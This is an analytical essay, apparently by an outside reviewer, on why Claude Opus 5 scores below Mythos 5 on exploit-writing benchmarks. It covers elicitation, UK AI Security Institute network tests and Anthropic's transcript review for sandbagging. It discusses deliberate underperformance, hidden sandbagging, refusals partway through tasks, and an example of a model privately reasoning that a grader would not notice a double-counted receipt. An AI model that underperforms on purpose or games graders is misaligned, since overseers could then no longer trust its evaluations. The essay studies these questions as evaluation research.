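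Later models weaken the explanation based on size. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Opus 5.5 also costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Running cost is an imperfect guide to size, but an Opus-class model can evidently write exploits at the Mythos level.

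It would help to know whether Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the practice it withheld from Opus 5. The cyber paragraph in the Opus 5 card's executive summary opens with the statement about training, and the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 omits it. The omission is at most a hint that Opus 5.5 got the practice, since a summary leaves out a lot.

### Strength of elicitation

For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the benchmark's own agent software and gave every model five trials per flaw. It allowed 300 turns and raised the time limit from five hours to twelve so that slower trials wouldn't run out of time. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 performed as well as it could have. Anthropic discloses less about the budget for the Firefox test.

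In biology trials, Anthropic found that Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work. Given 24 hours to design 30 proteins, Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of an early Opus 5 snapshot delivered 17, unranked, and the other delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. In a cyber test, a model with this habit could easily find a flaw but run out of budget before finishing the exploit.

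A small change to the prompt might raise Opus 5's cyber scores. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, the model scored worse at the highest effort settings because it made changes nobody had asked for. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic doesn't report trying anything similar on the cyber tests, or say whether better prompting would shrink the shortfall there.

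ExploitGym offers weak evidence against the explanation that Opus 5 simply runs out of time. In this benchmark, models turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits, and Anthropic ran it with limits of two and six hours. If slow checking were the main problem, Opus 5 should trail Mythos 5 most under the two-hour limit, but Anthropic describes it as approaching Mythos 5 there. However, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which makes small differences hard to trust.

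### Outside results

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reproduces the Institute's findings word for word. On the first network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, a result comparable to Mythos 5's. On the second, which has some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. It didn't finish the third, an industrial control system, but on average it got further than Mythos 5.

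The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. This confirmed finding conflicts with the idea that Opus 5 is weak at offensive cyber work in general. It also counts against an explanation based on long tasks, since these attacks need many steps in sequence. The CyScenarioBench result points the other way, but it is hard to give much weight to a benchmark with only nine challenges.

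The networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get through them by chaining known weaknesses, without turning a memory error into a new exploit. The institute's results therefore narrow any shortfall to exploit development, but they don't confirm that there is one.

Outside reviewers could feasibly check the exploit scores. For an earlier round of ExploitBench results, Anthropic gave its transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the scores. Anthropic mentions no such check in the Opus 5 card.

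### The sandbagging review

Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts to look for deliberate underperformance: 500 from biology tests of a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from cyber tests of the final model and 150 from AI research tests. An automatic grader flagged eighteen, two of them from the DNA-screening test. In the other sixteen, from cyber and AI research tests, Opus 5 found a way to get more points from the test's grader but decided not to use it because that would be cheating or would miss the purpose of the task.

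A model that declines to cheat can score lower than one that cheats. If all sixteen transcripts came from the cyber tests, they would make up 8% of the cyber sample, too few to explain a 36-point gap on Firefox unless they were concentrated there.

Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. For sandbagging to explain the Firefox gap, Opus 5 would have had to underperform deliberately in about 90 of 250 trials. A random sample of even twenty Firefox transcripts would almost certainly have caught some of these, provided the grader could recognise them. This supports the conclusion that Opus 5 did not sandbag openly.

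Hidden sandbagging is harder to exclude because transcripts of Opus 5 can omit considerations that affect what it does. In a separate study, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. During an expense audit, the descriptions included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care about a double-counted receipt, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader.

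### What the gap between finding and exploiting suggests

Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trails it at exploiting them. A lack of practice at writing exploits would produce this pattern, because a good programmer can learn to recognise dangerous bugs from ordinary debugging, while exploit writing involves techniques with few other uses. The same pattern would result from refusals that start only at the exploit stage, a filter that removed only exploit-writing material from the training data, or a habit of excessive checking. The pattern is mainly evidence against causes that would lower every cyber score, such as broad unlearning or a faulty terminal.

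It may also be partly an artifact of the tests. Anthropic found that every language model it tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside the browser engine's protective sandbox. Models seem to learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them, so scores on tests of finding may reach their ceiling sooner. If about a fifth of the OSS-Fuzz targets are beyond any current model, two models of different ability could both score around 80%. Opus 5 could then be somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 at finding flaws as well, without the difference appearing in the scores. Scores for individual targets would show whether both models fail on the same ones.

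### The verdict

Relative to the Mythos models, Opus 5 almost certainly wrote fewer working Firefox exploits than expected from its general ability. There is perhaps a 55% chance that the main cause is Mythos 5's greater practice at exploit development. There might be a 20% chance that it is Opus 5's working habits or an unsuitable test setup, a 10% chance that it is refusals partway through the task, and a 15% chance that it is something else, such as a narrow filter or hidden sandbagging. These probabilities are judgements, and another reviewer could reasonably change any of them by ten points or more.

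The score of 52% is best read as a lower bound on what Opus 5 can do, because nobody has published a result for a helpful-only version or for one with extra training on exploits. The exact figure seems to matter little, because Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. The one exception is that every user can use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a skill in which it shows no shortfall.

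Two disclosures would change this verdict most. The first is the ratio of exploit-development tasks in Opus 5's training to those in Mythos 5's, which Anthropic could give without revealing either total. If the two models had similar amounts, the leading explanation would fail. The second is a breakdown of the 87 Firefox trials in which Opus 5 stopped at half credit, by whether each ended in a refusal, an exhausted budget or a failed attempt. If most were refusals or ran out of budget, the low score would be largely a measurement gap, and Opus 5 could be close to Mythos 5 at writing exploits.
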